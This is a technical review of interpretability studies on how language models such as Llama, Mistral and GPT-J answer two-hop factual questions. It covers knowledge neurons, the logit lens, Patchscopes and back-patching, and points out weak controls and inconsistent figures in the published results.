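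The first-hop score might also fall for a reason unrelated to recall. The researchers found the first-hop neurons by asking the model who makes the Holden Caprice and selecting those that helped it write "General Motors". In the two-hop question without CoT, the correct answer is "Mary Barra", so the model doesn't need to write "General Motors". Neurons that help produce the company's name could therefore be less active even if the model has correctly identified the company.

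### Forcing recall up and down

To test whether these neurons affect two-hop answers, the researchers changed their activations while the models answered without CoT. For questions that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the activations of the fact's neurons by an unreported factor greater than one. For questions that it had got right, they set the activations to zero. As a control, they did the same to as many random neurons as there were for both facts.

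| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers fixed by amplifying** | | | |
| First-hop neurons | 18.2% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Second-hop neurons | 28.6% | 30.4% | 34.5% |
| Both | 31.1% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Random neurons | 2.7% | 17.8% | 0.9% |
| **Right answers broken by suppressing** | | | |
| First-hop neurons | 32.3% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Second-hop neurons | 46.7% | 50.8% | 53.0% |
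| Both | 77.3% | 63.9% | 91.6% |
| Random neurons | 9.0% | 25.5% | 3.7% |

Amplifying both sets fixed 31 to 38% of the wrong answers. The average across the three models is 34.7%, which is presumably the source of the claim about "more than a third" of errors. That claim leaves out the control, in which random neurons were amplified. In Llama 2, the control fixed 17.8% of the wrong answers, about half as many as amplifying both sets. Almost any disturbance can apparently correct some of Llama 2's errors, and its right answers are also easily disrupted. Changing random neurons had little effect on Llama 3, so its results are the most convincing.

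Random neurons are also a weak control. Doubling or switching off most neurons has little effect on any given answer, whereas the researchers chose the knowledge neurons for their large effect. Balogh acknowledges a similar problem with the GPT-2 results, where the excess of routing neurons among the top-ranked ones would be smaller in a comparison with equally influential neurons. A fairer control would be the knowledge neurons of an unrelated fact that are just as active during the question. If suppressing those also made most of the right answers wrong, the experiment would show little about the particular facts.

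The printed amplification results are also inconsistent with each other. Besides the share of wrong answers fixed, the researchers report the change in overall accuracy, and one should follow from the other. Mistral got 35.91% of the questions wrong, so fixing 31.05% of these should raise its accuracy by

$$35.91 \times 0.3105 \approx 11.2 \text{ points}$$

but the printed rise is 15.11 points. The figures for Mistral's random control are impossible. Fixing 2.74% of the wrong answers cannot raise overall accuracy by 4.57 points, because it could not do so even if every answer had been wrong. A missing digit might explain this, since fixing 12.74% would give a rise of 4.57 points.

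For the Llama models, the published rises are too small, by 14 to 18% in Llama 2 and by about a third in Llama 3. The researchers amplified neurons only for questions the model had got wrong, so damage to correct answers can't explain the shortfall. Llama 3's four figures would all be consistent with an original error rate of 21%, but its reported accuracy implies 31%.

If the accuracy changes are correct and the percentages are not, amplifying both sets fixed 42% of the wrong answers in Mistral, 29% in Llama 2 and 26% in Llama 3, compared with 13%, 15% and 1% for the random controls. Amplification still does better than the control in every model, but the size of the effect and the order of the models are uncertain. Mistral's first-hop neurons no longer show any clear effect, because amplifying them raised accuracy by 3.92 points, less than the 4.57 points for the larger set of random neurons.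 The suppression results are more consistent, with the printed changes in accuracy within a point of the expected values in all three models, both for the two sets together and for the random control.

On either reading, amplification did not correct most wrong answers. This may be partly because it multiplies the existing activation, so it does almost nothing when that activation is near zero, although doubling an activation of 1.5 makes a real difference. The method can strengthen weak recall but can't produce recall where there is none, so the share of errors it fixes could understate how many errors come from failed recall.

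If amplifying the neurons corrects the answer, that doesn't show that recall was weak, either. The model could have identified General Motors, but too late for the layers that hold the fact about its chairperson. Amplifying the neurons in those layers could still produce "Mary Barra" by making up for the missing cue, so a corrected answer doesn't distinguish weak recall from late recall.

### Recalling a fact or producing a word

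The second-hop neurons are the hardest to interpret. The researchers found them by asking who chairs General Motors and selecting the neurons that made "Mary Barra" more likely. "Mary Barra" is also the correct answer to the two-hop question, so amplifying these neurons pushes the model towards that answer whether or not it has identified the company in the question. A neuron that only promotes the word "Barra" could be selected and then correct the model's answer when amplified. If Niu and colleagues are right that knowledge neurons capture patterns of words rather than knowledge, some of the second-hop neurons may well do only this.

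The first-hop neurons provide a better test because they make "General Motors" more likely, which is a wrong answer to the two-hop question. In Llama 3, amplifying these neurons corrected 21% of the wrong answers, compared with 1% for random neurons. Suppressing them made 38% of the right answers wrong, compared with 4%. If amplification only promoted words, it should have made the model more likely to stop at the company's name. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that these neurons contribute something useful for the second step, though some of them may respond to the general topic, such as cars or companies, rather than to the exact fact. The evidence from amplification is much weaker in Llama 2, where the first-hop neurons corrected only slightly more answers than random ones.

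No one appears to have repeated the KN Score experiments on newer models. In the closest later work, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the neurons for the bridge entity from the ones for the answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin.

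For the Dallas question, their attribution method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 whose existing, automatically written descriptions were informative, and sorted them into six groups. One group relates to Texas. Another helps the model name capitals in general. A third, made up of three neurons in the last two layers, promotes the word "Austin". One of these three is described as responding to words ending in "un", which has nothing to do with Texas or capitals. A method that scores neurons by how much they raise the probability of "Austin" could easily select it as a knowledge neuron.

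Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's new top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. The second step evidently still worked but started from the wrong state, as one would expect if the model goes through Texas to reach Austin.

They also varied a single neuron from the group that helps to name a capital. In most of the 50 questions, changing this neuron's activation alone switched the model's first choice from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Small models often make the same mistake on two-hop questions. Here, the model had the state available, and the neuron affected whether it went on to the capital.

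This experiment has limits too. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons by hand and chose the multiplier for each group separately. Changing one of the six groups, for the general idea of a state, made no difference to the model's first choice of answer. All 50 questions involve the same two relations, about places mentioned constantly in American text. The experiment shows that Llama 3.1 can use a bridge entity internally, but it doesn't measure how often the model does so for less familiar facts.

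In their comparison of attribution methods on a test of grammatical agreement, a newer method called RelP gave smaller and more reliable sets of neurons than integrated gradients in almost every setting. They also cite earlier work that found integrated gradients noisy in deep models. The TFRKN sets come from integrated gradients in 32-layer models, so they probably include some neurons that have little to do with the fact. Such noise would tend to hide a real effect of the facts' neurons rather than create a false one.

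*ACE* (2025) reports that some neurons in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, which it calls query neurons, can represent a subject that the question never names, and that they activate "value" neurons in sequence along the chain of facts. If recall works this way, its order matters as well as its strength. A KN Score averages over all of a fact's neurons regardless of layer, so it cannot show whether the first fact became active in time to trigger the second.

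### Right answers with inactive neurons

The TFRKN researchers also used KN Scores to look for shortcuts among the correct answers. They compared each fact's score in the two-hop question with a threshold based on its score in the single-hop question. They counted an answer as genuine multi-hop reasoning if both scores were above their thresholds, and as a shortcut if either was below. Without CoT, shortcuts made up 44.3% of Mistral's correct answers, 39.5% of Llama 2's and 28.1% of Llama 3's.

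These percentages could change a lot with the threshold, and the researchers don't report its value. If a fact had to reach 90% of its single-hop score to count as recalled, a fact with a typical fall of 11% would not count. At 80%, it would, and the answer might no longer count as a shortcut. The figures are therefore better for comparing conditions within the study than for estimating how often models take shortcuts.

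In most of the shortcuts, the second-hop neurons were active and the first-hop neurons were not. Both sets were inactive in only a few. The researchers suggest that the models skip the first fact and go straight to the second. For the Holden question, the models would connect "chairperson" with Mary Barra without identifying General Motors as the manufacturer.

The way they chose the neurons could produce the same pattern. Second-hop neurons promote the final answer, so they are likely to be active whenever the model gives that answer, however it got there. First-hop neurons promote a name that the model doesn't have to write. A model that recalled both facts could therefore still show active second-hop neurons and less active first-hop ones. The Paris sentences suggest this explanation is incomplete, because the neurons were clearly less active when the model reached "Paris" without recalling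 the capital. Even so, inactive first-hop neurons alone don't show that the model skipped the first fact. Tests that remove part of the question avoid this problem because they don't rely on neurons.

### Activation with chain-of-thought

The researchers measured the same neurons under zero-shot CoT, where the model reasons step by step without examples, and few-shot CoT, where the prompt first shows worked examples. The table gives the average KN Score for each fact in the single-hop question and the percentage change from that baseline in the two-hop question.

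| | Mistral 7B, first hop | Mistral 7B, second hop | Llama 2 7B, first hop | Llama 2 7B, second hop | Llama 3 8B, first hop | Llama 3 8B, second hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop score | 2.44 | 2.61 | 2.01 | 1.89 | 1.70 | 1.72 |
| No CoT | −10.8% | −11.8% | −13.2% | −8.2% | −10.8% | −9.0% |
| Zero-shot CoT | +11.6% | −8.5% | −2.5% | −8.3% | +11.2% | +6.2% |
| Few-shot CoT | +17.4% | +2.4% | +1.3% | +2.5% | +13.0% | +7.3% |

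With few-shot CoT, all six scores rose above the single-hop baseline. Mistral's first-hop score, which had fallen from 2.44 to 2.18 without CoT, reached 2.86. Zero-shot CoT raised the first-hop score in every model, but the second-hop score stayed below the baseline in Mistral and Llama 2. Llama 2's second-hop score was slightly lower than without CoT, contrary to the researchers' statement that both kinds of CoT raise both scores.

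They suggest that without examples, a model may identify the bridge entity but not know which fact about it to look up next, and that few-shot examples would make this clear. That is plausible, but the examples could also help in ways unrelated to the reasoning itself. The study doesn't test a model that sees the examples and then answers immediately, so it can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of writing out the steps.

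The researchers also note that higher KN Scores went with higher accuracy. Llama 3 with few-shot CoT had the largest combined rise and the highest accuracy. But Llama 3 was already the most accurate model without CoT, and the comparison covers only a handful of models and prompts. Checking whether a single model more often answers correctly on questions with higher scores would be a better test.

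Shortcuts also became less common. With zero-shot CoT, they fell to 29.2% of correct answers in Mistral, 35.7% in Llama 2 and 4.3% in Llama 3. With few-shot CoT, they fell to 8.8%, 11.0% and 2.4%. This largely repeats the first result, because shortcuts are by definition answers with low KN Scores. If CoT raises the scores for any reason, it will usually reduce the number of shortcuts.

The interventions could have provided more independent evidence. The researchers repeated them with CoT and concluded that CoT increases the benefit of amplifying the neurons and reduces the harm from suppressing them. However, suppressing both facts' neurons in Llama 2 made 71.8% of right answers wrong with zero-shot CoT, compared with 63.9% without CoT. Where CoT does reduce the harm, it may strengthen recall, or the model may simply continue from the text after writing the company's name.

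Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, provide some evidence that CoT doesn't make neurons more active in general. They counted the feed-forward neurons with positive activation in six models, with and without CoT. In Llama 3.1 70B, CoT generally lowered the count. On a set of multiple-choice maths questions, for example, it fell from about 820,000 to about 790,000 per token. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts, CoT also reduced the number of active neurons in the final layers. If the TFRKN models behave similarly, the rise in KN Scores is specific to some neurons. The comparison is indirect, because a neuron counts as active however small its activation, and the study didn't look at neurons for particular facts.

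The same study found that few-shot examples influence accuracy through their format. On a set of school maths problems, the more closely a model's answers followed the expected structure of reasoning steps, the more accurate it was, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.92 across models. An improvement with few-shot CoT therefore can't be credited to recall alone, though recall on factual questions may also improve.

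The simplest explanation for the higher scores is that CoT changes what the model has to write. With CoT, a model answering the Holden question will usually write that General Motors makes the car. That is almost the same task as the first single-hop question, so neurons that help to produce "General Motors" should be active again. Once the name is in the text, what remains is close to the second single-hop question. The model recalls both facts in this case, but CoT helps by splitting the question in two rather than by improving the model's ability to combine facts internally.

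One of the study's results fits this explanation. When the researchers put a false statement about the bridge entity before the question, the KN Score for the first-hop fact rose, even though the statement concerned the second-hop fact. They suggest that the entity's name prompted the model to recall the entity's connection to the subject.

If CoT only turned a two-hop question into two single-hop ones, the KN Scores should return to roughly their single-hop baseline. Llama 2's scores with few-shot CoT do, at 1.3% and 2.5% above it. The first-hop scores in Mistral and Llama 3 rise well above the baseline, and the second-hop scores with zero-shot CoT in Mistral and Llama 2 stay below it. These differences could reflect real changes in recall or depend on which tokens the researchers used for the measurement. Researchers could test how much of the effect comes from the name alone by supplying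 "General Motors" without asking for reasoning, then measuring the second-hop neurons as the model begins its answer.

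## Tracing the intermediate answer through the layers

The activity of a fact's neurons suggests whether a model is using the fact, but not which entity the model has identified or in which layer. Both details matter if models fail because they identify the bridge entity too late. Researchers have therefore tried to read entity names directly from hidden states, mostly with the logit lens and Patchscopes.

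### Reading a name from a hidden state

Normally, a model turns only its final hidden state into a prediction. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist showed in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, that the same step often gives sensible results when applied to earlier hidden states. This is the logit lens:

$$p_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^l)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary after the model's top layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Most versions also normalise the hidden state before applying $W_U$. If the state at layer 20 gives "General" a high probability during the Holden question, the model may have identified the company. In a 48-layer GPT-2, the lens usually showed nonsense or a vaguely suitable word in the early layers, and something close to the final prediction well before the top. According to the post, hidden states probably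 contain other information that the lens can't show.

The lens is least reliable in the lower layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) includes an example from GPT-Neo 2.7B in which nothing interpretable appears before layer 21. One likely reason is that layers represent the same thing differently, and $W_U$ suits only the last layer. Names with several tokens are also a problem, because some studies check only the first token. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* that "United" could be the start of the United Kingdom or the United States.

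*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that handles both problems better. The experimenter runs the model on the question and saves a hidden state, for example the one at "Caprice". They then run the model on an unrelated prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, "x". They replace the hidden state of "x" with the saved one and let the model continue. If it writes that General Motors is an American carmaker, they count General Motors as decodable from the saved state. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this for the last token of "Alexander the Great", working up from the lower layers, the model described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

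Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers above the patched one can add information. These layers receive nothing more from the original question, but they can still use the model's stored facts. A state that represents something like "Lennon's wife" might therefore produce "Yoko Ono" even though it did not yet contain the name. The logit lens avoids this problem by skipping the remaining layers, but it misses names that only those layers could reveal.

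Neither method can show that the model uses the decoded name, because a hidden state can carry information that no later layer uses. Testing for use requires an intervention, as it does with knowledge neurons.

### How often each hop shows up

Yang and colleagues combined the logit lens with an intervention and tested Llama 2 at three sizes on 45,595 two-hop prompts covering 52 combinations of relations. In their example, the model must identify the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Their recall score is the log probability that the lens gives to the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". To test the first hop, they checked whether this score was higher than when the phrase described someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'".

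At the best layer, it was higher in 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion model. Chance would give 50%. Changing the relation instead, to something like "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", gave 63% and 76%.

For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha \nabla_h \mathrm{Recall}(h)$$

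where $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge. They then asked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". For a very small nudge, they did so in 64% of prompts in the 7-billion model and 61% in the 70-billion one, again at the best layer. This is causal evidence that the bridge entity affects the answer, but it concerns only the direction of the change. The effect could be far too small to alter what the model writes.

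Both signs appeared together in up to 46% of prompts in the 7-billion model, which Yang and colleagues compare with a chance level of 25%. That baseline is too low for judging whether the hops are connected. Two unrelated signs that appear in 71% and 64% of prompts would coincide in

$$0.71 \times 0.64 \approx 45\%$$

of them. The calculation is approximate because the two peaks come from neighbouring layers, but it suggests that the second hop was hardly more common in prompts where the first had shown up.

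Results also varied widely between kinds of question, which the averages hide. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both signs appeared in more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 kinds, including questions about the national anthem of a country described by its president. (The abstract gives this figure as more than 80%, but that was the threshold for each hop separately, and 64% is 80% squared.) Other kinds showed almost no evidence of two-hop reasoning.

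### Where the two hops happen

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the layers where each hop takes place. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and compared the prompts that six models completed correctly with those they got wrong despite having both facts stored. In this example, they looked for John Lennon at "Imagine", where the description of him ends, and for Yoko Ono at the final "is".

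When the models answered correctly, the intermediate answer (Lennon in the example) was decodable at the end of the first hop in 46 to 75% of questions, depending on the model. The final answer was decodable at the last token in 71 to 86%. The table gives the average layer at which each answer first became decodable.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Correct answer, right answers | Correct answer, wrong answers |
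|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In every row, the bridge entity appears before the answer, as expected if the model works through the hops in order. The evidence that failures come from a late first hop is weaker. Llama 3 8B took three layers longer to reach the bridge entity when its final answer was wrong, but in Llama 2 7B the delay was only 0.2 layers. In two models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures.

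The last column covers questions that the models got wrong, yet Biran and colleagues could still decode the correct answer at the last token in 33 to 65% of them. Some of these hits may come from the method, which patched each hidden state into every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them named the right person. For a 32-layer model, that is 96 attempts per hidden state. But if even some of the hits are genuine, the model in those cases had computed the answer, or nearly computed it, and then written something else.

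Biran and colleagues also checked when information moves from the end of the first hop to the last token, partly by blocking attention between the two positions over seven layers at a time. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the first sign of a transfer came at layer 10.2 on average, after the bridge entity became decodable. When it failed, the first sign came at layer 7.5, over four layers before the bridge entity became decodable. Information may therefore have moved from "Imagine" to the last token before the model had identified the person the phrase described.

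This is better support for a timing problem than the bridge entity's layer alone, and the transfer also came earlier in failures in four of the other five models. However, the test was looser for failures. Blocking attention counted for correct answers only if it made the answer wrong, but it counted for failures if it changed the text at all. That could make transfers in failures seem earlier than they were.

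### Back-patching

If the second hop fails because the bridge entity arrives too late, giving it to earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching:

1. They run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one token after a late layer.
2. They run the same question again and put the saved state back at the same token, but in an earlier layer.
3. The model continues from there, so the information passes through some of the layers a second time.

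The method needs no training and no knowledge of the bridge entity. The experimenters tried every pair of a later and an earlier layer, both at the end of the first hop and at the last token. At the last token, at least one pair produced the correct answer for 36% of failures in Llama 2 13B, 47% in Llama 3 8B and 58% in Llama 3 70B. At the end of the first hop, the share ranged from 32% to 66% across the six models.

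Those percentages are for the best of a great many attempts. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. Suppose that each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right name for some unrelated reason, and that the pairs were independent. Then the chance that at least one of 496 would succeed is

$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%$$

Real layer pairs are not independent, since neighbouring ones often do nearly the same thing, and nobody knows the true rate of accidental successes. A useful control would count how often the same search produces a particular wrong name, such as the spouse of a different musician. Biran and colleagues present their figures as back-patching's potential rather than the accuracy of a usable method, because an experimenter would have to choose the layers without knowing the answer. They also report that back-patching preserved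 every answer that was already right, but this means only that, for each answer, at least one pair left it intact.

The pattern of successful pairs of source and target layers is more informative than the total number of successes, because chance successes should be spread more evenly. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the last token worked best when it moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones. At the end of the first hop, moving a state into the upper layers almost never helped, presumably because too few layers remained.

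Even so, a success at the last token doesn't show that the second hop happened too late. It would show this if the saved state contained the bridge entity and the lower layers then used it to look up the answer. But the saved state may also contain the answer itself, which was decodable there in many failures, and a second pass might simply make it strong enough to become the output.

### Why writing the name down could help

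These experiments suggest that CoT may help by giving the model more layers to work with. A model that identifies General Motors only in its last layers has few left to find the company's chairperson, but writing the name lets the model process it again from the first layer. Back-patching does part of this by moving information from later layers to earlier ones without generating any text.

Biran and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B's failures, the bridge entity first became decodable at layer 11.9 of 32. About 20 layers remained, so a shortage of layers doesn't quite explain the failures. Either the layers needed for the next lookup would have to be even earlier, or the last token would have to receive the entity's name much later.

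*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) describes which layers those might be in Llama 2 7B. When the model completes "Mozart's mother is", layers 7 to 20 gather what it associates with Mozart, including both of his parents. Layers 20 to 31 then select his mother. For "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model would have to do this for Mozart and then again for his mother, Maria. When the model failed, the last token drew on information about Maria at around layer 28. This was too late to use layers 7 to 20, so only the last few layers could contribute to the second hop.

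Yu and colleagues compared the scores of three names on 568 questions about relatives. The correct answer, such as Leopold, came first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity, such as Maria, in 42.4%, and the first person's own spouse, such as Mozart's, in 5.3%. The state at "mother" is the same as in the shorter prompt "Mozart's mother is", because that token has no access to the words after it. Its upper layers therefore already favor "Maria" as the next word. When the last token draws on those layers, Leopold becomes somewhat more likely but Maria more likely still. Yu and colleagues conclude that their results only partly agree with the idea of hopping too late, since the second hop does begin but the bridge entity then outscores the correct answer.

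As a remedy, Yu and colleagues built an extra attention component that gives a lower layer access to hidden states from higher layers in a previous pass. In a one-layer model trained on two-digit addition, it raised accuracy from 83.8% to 93.8%, about as much as adding a second layer did. In Llama 3 8B, it raised accuracy on the kind of question Biran and colleagues used from 11.5% to 47.8%, without changing the model's original weights. However, Yu and colleagues trained the component for the task and compared the result with the original model, so some of the gain may come from the training. Comparing it with an equally small component that has access only to the usual layers would show how much of the gain comes from the higher layers.

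More layers help only if they can carry out the next step. The upper layers of Zhang and colleagues' small transformer had not learned to do this for some facts. When the model answered a single-hop question, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only converted it into output. Extra training on looking up facts from hidden states improved performance on the combinations that had failed, as did a looped design that runs hidden states through the same layers again.

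Written reasoning also replaces any mixture of candidates in the hidden state with a single, familiar name. Re-routing the hidden state without writing the name can separate this effect from that of depth. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this with a Patchscope designed to imitate CoT, and reached 50% accuracy on two-step questions, compared with 36% for ordinary CoT and 20% for direct answers. Models may therefore not need the written name to complete the second step.

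That result didn't hold for another set of models and questions. Li and colleagues applied the same technique to questions that two small models had failed, and measured the share on which the correct answer became more probable than the original wrong one. In Llama 2 7B, that share fell from 59.5% to 53.0%, and in OpenAlpaca 3B it barely changed. Biran and colleagues expect CoT to work far better than back-patching when the goal is only to get correct answers.

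### Erasing and swapping the bridge entity

Researchers can test whether a model goes through the bridge entity by removing that entity or replacing it with another. Li and colleagues removed it by changing the hidden state at the last token so that the logit lens gave the bridge entity's tokens the lowest score in the vocabulary, while keeping the other scores as close as possible to their original values. In Llama 2 7B, doing this between layers 15 and 20 lowered the probability of the correct answer. Erasing random tokens had almost no effect.

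Erasing random tokens is a weak control. Removing "France" could also remove some information about French politics from the hidden state, which would make "Emmanuel Macron" less likely even if the model never used France as a step. Erasing another country that is just as prominent in the hidden state would be a stricter control.

To repair the questions the model got wrong, Li and colleagues first copied the output of one component at a time from a run on the second-hop question, which names the bridge entity, into a run on the two-hop question. Attention at the last token in layers 18 and 19 made the most difference. They then edited the weights of that attention so that it would produce the same output on the two-hop question as on the second-hop question.

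For example, Llama 2 had answered that the creator of C. Auguste Dupin was from France. Dupin is a fictional French detective, but Edgar Allan Poe, who invented him, was American. After an edit based on this question alone, the model also changed its answer about where Dupin's creator died, from Paris to Baltimore. The edit can't have worked just by promoting "United States", because that wouldn't have corrected the city. It seems to have made Poe available for other questions about him, as one would expect if the model's error lay in the first hop. This is a selected example, but across the test set, edits also raised the probability of correct answers to other questions with the same first hop.

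The clearest way to test a bridge entity is to swap it for another, because researchers can then predict a particular new answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Arora and colleagues later based their experiments on neurons in Llama 3.1 on the same question.

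Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the feed-forward layers' output using 30 million "features". Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers traced which features influenced which others, and grouped the important ones by hand. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed.

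They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered Sacramento. A direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not produce California's capital, so the model must be able to look up a capital from its internal representation of a state. The tracing also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

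This is strong evidence about one very familiar question. It doesn't show how often the model reasons this way, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The swap also reveals little about failures, since the model already answered the Dallas question correctly.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model works through the hops in order, each bridge entity must appear before whatever depends on it. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2026 on longer chains, using Patchscopes and the MQuAKE questions that Llama 3 8B and GPT-J answered correctly. The table compares the average layer at which the first bridge entity became decodable at the end of the subject's name with the average layer at which the final answer became decodable at the last token.

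| | Llama 3 8B, first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B, answer | GPT-J, first bridge entity | GPT-J, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| Three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| Four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-hop questions, the answer appeared in Llama 3 at layer 4.24, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. A strict sequence of hops can't explain it, because the bridge entity would then have to appear before the answer.

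Each average includes only the questions where that name was decodable, so the two averages may cover different questions. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the two layers question by question in Llama 3. Among the 116 four-hop questions where both names were decodable, the answer became decodable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity in 70%, compared with 46% of three-hop and 37% of two-hop questions. The two-hop figure is surprisingly high, given that the answer appeared more than five layers later on average. Either many two-hop answers bypass the bridge entity, or the first decodable layer is a very noisy measurement for a single question.

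There are good reasons to suspect noise. Hidden states from the lowest layers carry little information about the question, and Patchscopes then tends to produce common names, such as countries and cities, which sometimes match the answer by chance. One chance match at layer 2 sets the first decodable layer to 2, so these matches can only make a name seem to appear earlier. If the answers to longer questions are more often well-known places, the effect would grow with the number of hops even if the model reasoned in the same way.

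Liu and colleagues tried to remove such accidents by keeping only the 10% of generated texts that most resembled the question. When they applied this filter across the whole dataset, the answer appeared at layer 5.76 and the first bridge entity at 5.93, almost the same layer. When they applied it to each question separately, the layers were 5.10 and 5.88. The answer still appeared before the bridge entity in both cases, but by a smaller margin, and in the averages this order occurs only for Llama 3 with four hops. Similarity to the question is also an imperfect sign that a text reflects what the hidden state contains. It would be more direct to check how often the same states yield the answer to a different question of the same type.

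Liu and colleagues propose an explanation for the inversion: models recall facts broadly and then select from them. On this account, the lower feed-forward layers recall many things associated with the words so far. Each new word in the question can prompt further recall, so a likely answer may come up at the last token before the model has identified every bridge entity. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the answer. A step-by-step sequence is one path this process can take, perhaps the most common one for two-hop questions.

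They tested whether the early recall matters by running causal tracing in reverse, putting activations from a run with a corrupted subject into a normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing the lower layers at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the correct answer more than disturbing them at the subject, especially for longer chains. In Llama 3, disturbing them at the last few tokens had much less effect than at the subject. These results do not match the early-recall finding well, because the early answers appear in Llama 3, where disturbing the early layers at the end of the question has relatively little effect, while GPT-J depends on those layers but shows no inversion in its averages.

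Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching a late hidden state into an early layer helps because it strengthens weak recall there, and that writing out the bridge entity in CoT helps because it adds a useful cue to the context. Writing the name both supplies the cue and lets the model process it from the first layer, so the depth explanation predicts the same improvement. An experiment would have to vary these two effects separately to tell which matters more.

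## Correct answers that skip the intermediate fact

Llama 3 8B may not always need the bridge entity if it can sometimes produce the final answer before that entity is decodable. The most obvious alternative is a direct association between the subject and the answer. In one MQuAKE question, the task is to name the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO. The bridge entity is Jack Dorsey and the answer is the United States. A model trained on thousands of pages that mention both Twitter and the United States could answer correctly without having learned who ran the company.

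The rest of the question may also favour one answer regardless of the subject. Qwen 2 72B correctly answers Albert Einstein when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the Norwegian actress Turid Balke was born. It gives the same answer when the prompt leaves her out and says only "in the year". Sometimes part of the subject's name is enough. A model can name the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is without recalling anything about the university, because "Washington" already suggests the United States.

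### Subjects and answers that appear together

In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where a model could have learned to link a question's subject directly to its final answer. For 3,000 MQuAKE questions with two to four hops, they counted how often the subject and answer appear together in English Wikipedia and in a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma, a public training corpus. In Wikipedia, more than two-thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once, and some did over 10,000 times. The counts in the two corpora had a correlation of 0.74, so Ju and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data in general.

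Twitter and the United States appeared together 35,435 times in Wikipedia, while Jerry Rivers, an American musician, and Donald Trump never did. A model asked for the head of state of Rivers's country would probably have to work out the country first. But some counts look too high to reflect a real association. Fanta and Atlanta, where its manufacturer is based, supposedly appeared together 25,834 times. A search that also matched "fantasy" and "fantastic" would explain this.

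To find out whether models use these opportunities, Ju and colleagues compared the neurons that matter for a multi-hop question with those that matter for its single hops. They found both sets in GPT-J with integrated gradients and computed the overlap

$$O = \frac{|N_{\text{single}} \cap N_{\text{multi}}|}{|N_{\text{single}}|}$$

where $N_{\text{single}}$ contains the important neurons for the single-hop questions and $N_{\text{multi}}$ those for the multi-hop question. They took a low overlap as a sign of a shortcut. The table gives the overlap in per cent for three settings of the cut-off that decides which neurons count as important.

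| | Cut-off 0.1 | Cut-off 0.2 | Cut-off 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, pair appears together up to 10 times | 3.09 | 3.41 | 7.67 |
| Immediate answer, more than 10 times | 2.40 | 2.89 | 6.76 |
| CoT, up to 10 times | 3.01 | 3.61 | 8.08 |
| CoT, more than 10 times | 2.73 | 3.46 | 7.82 |

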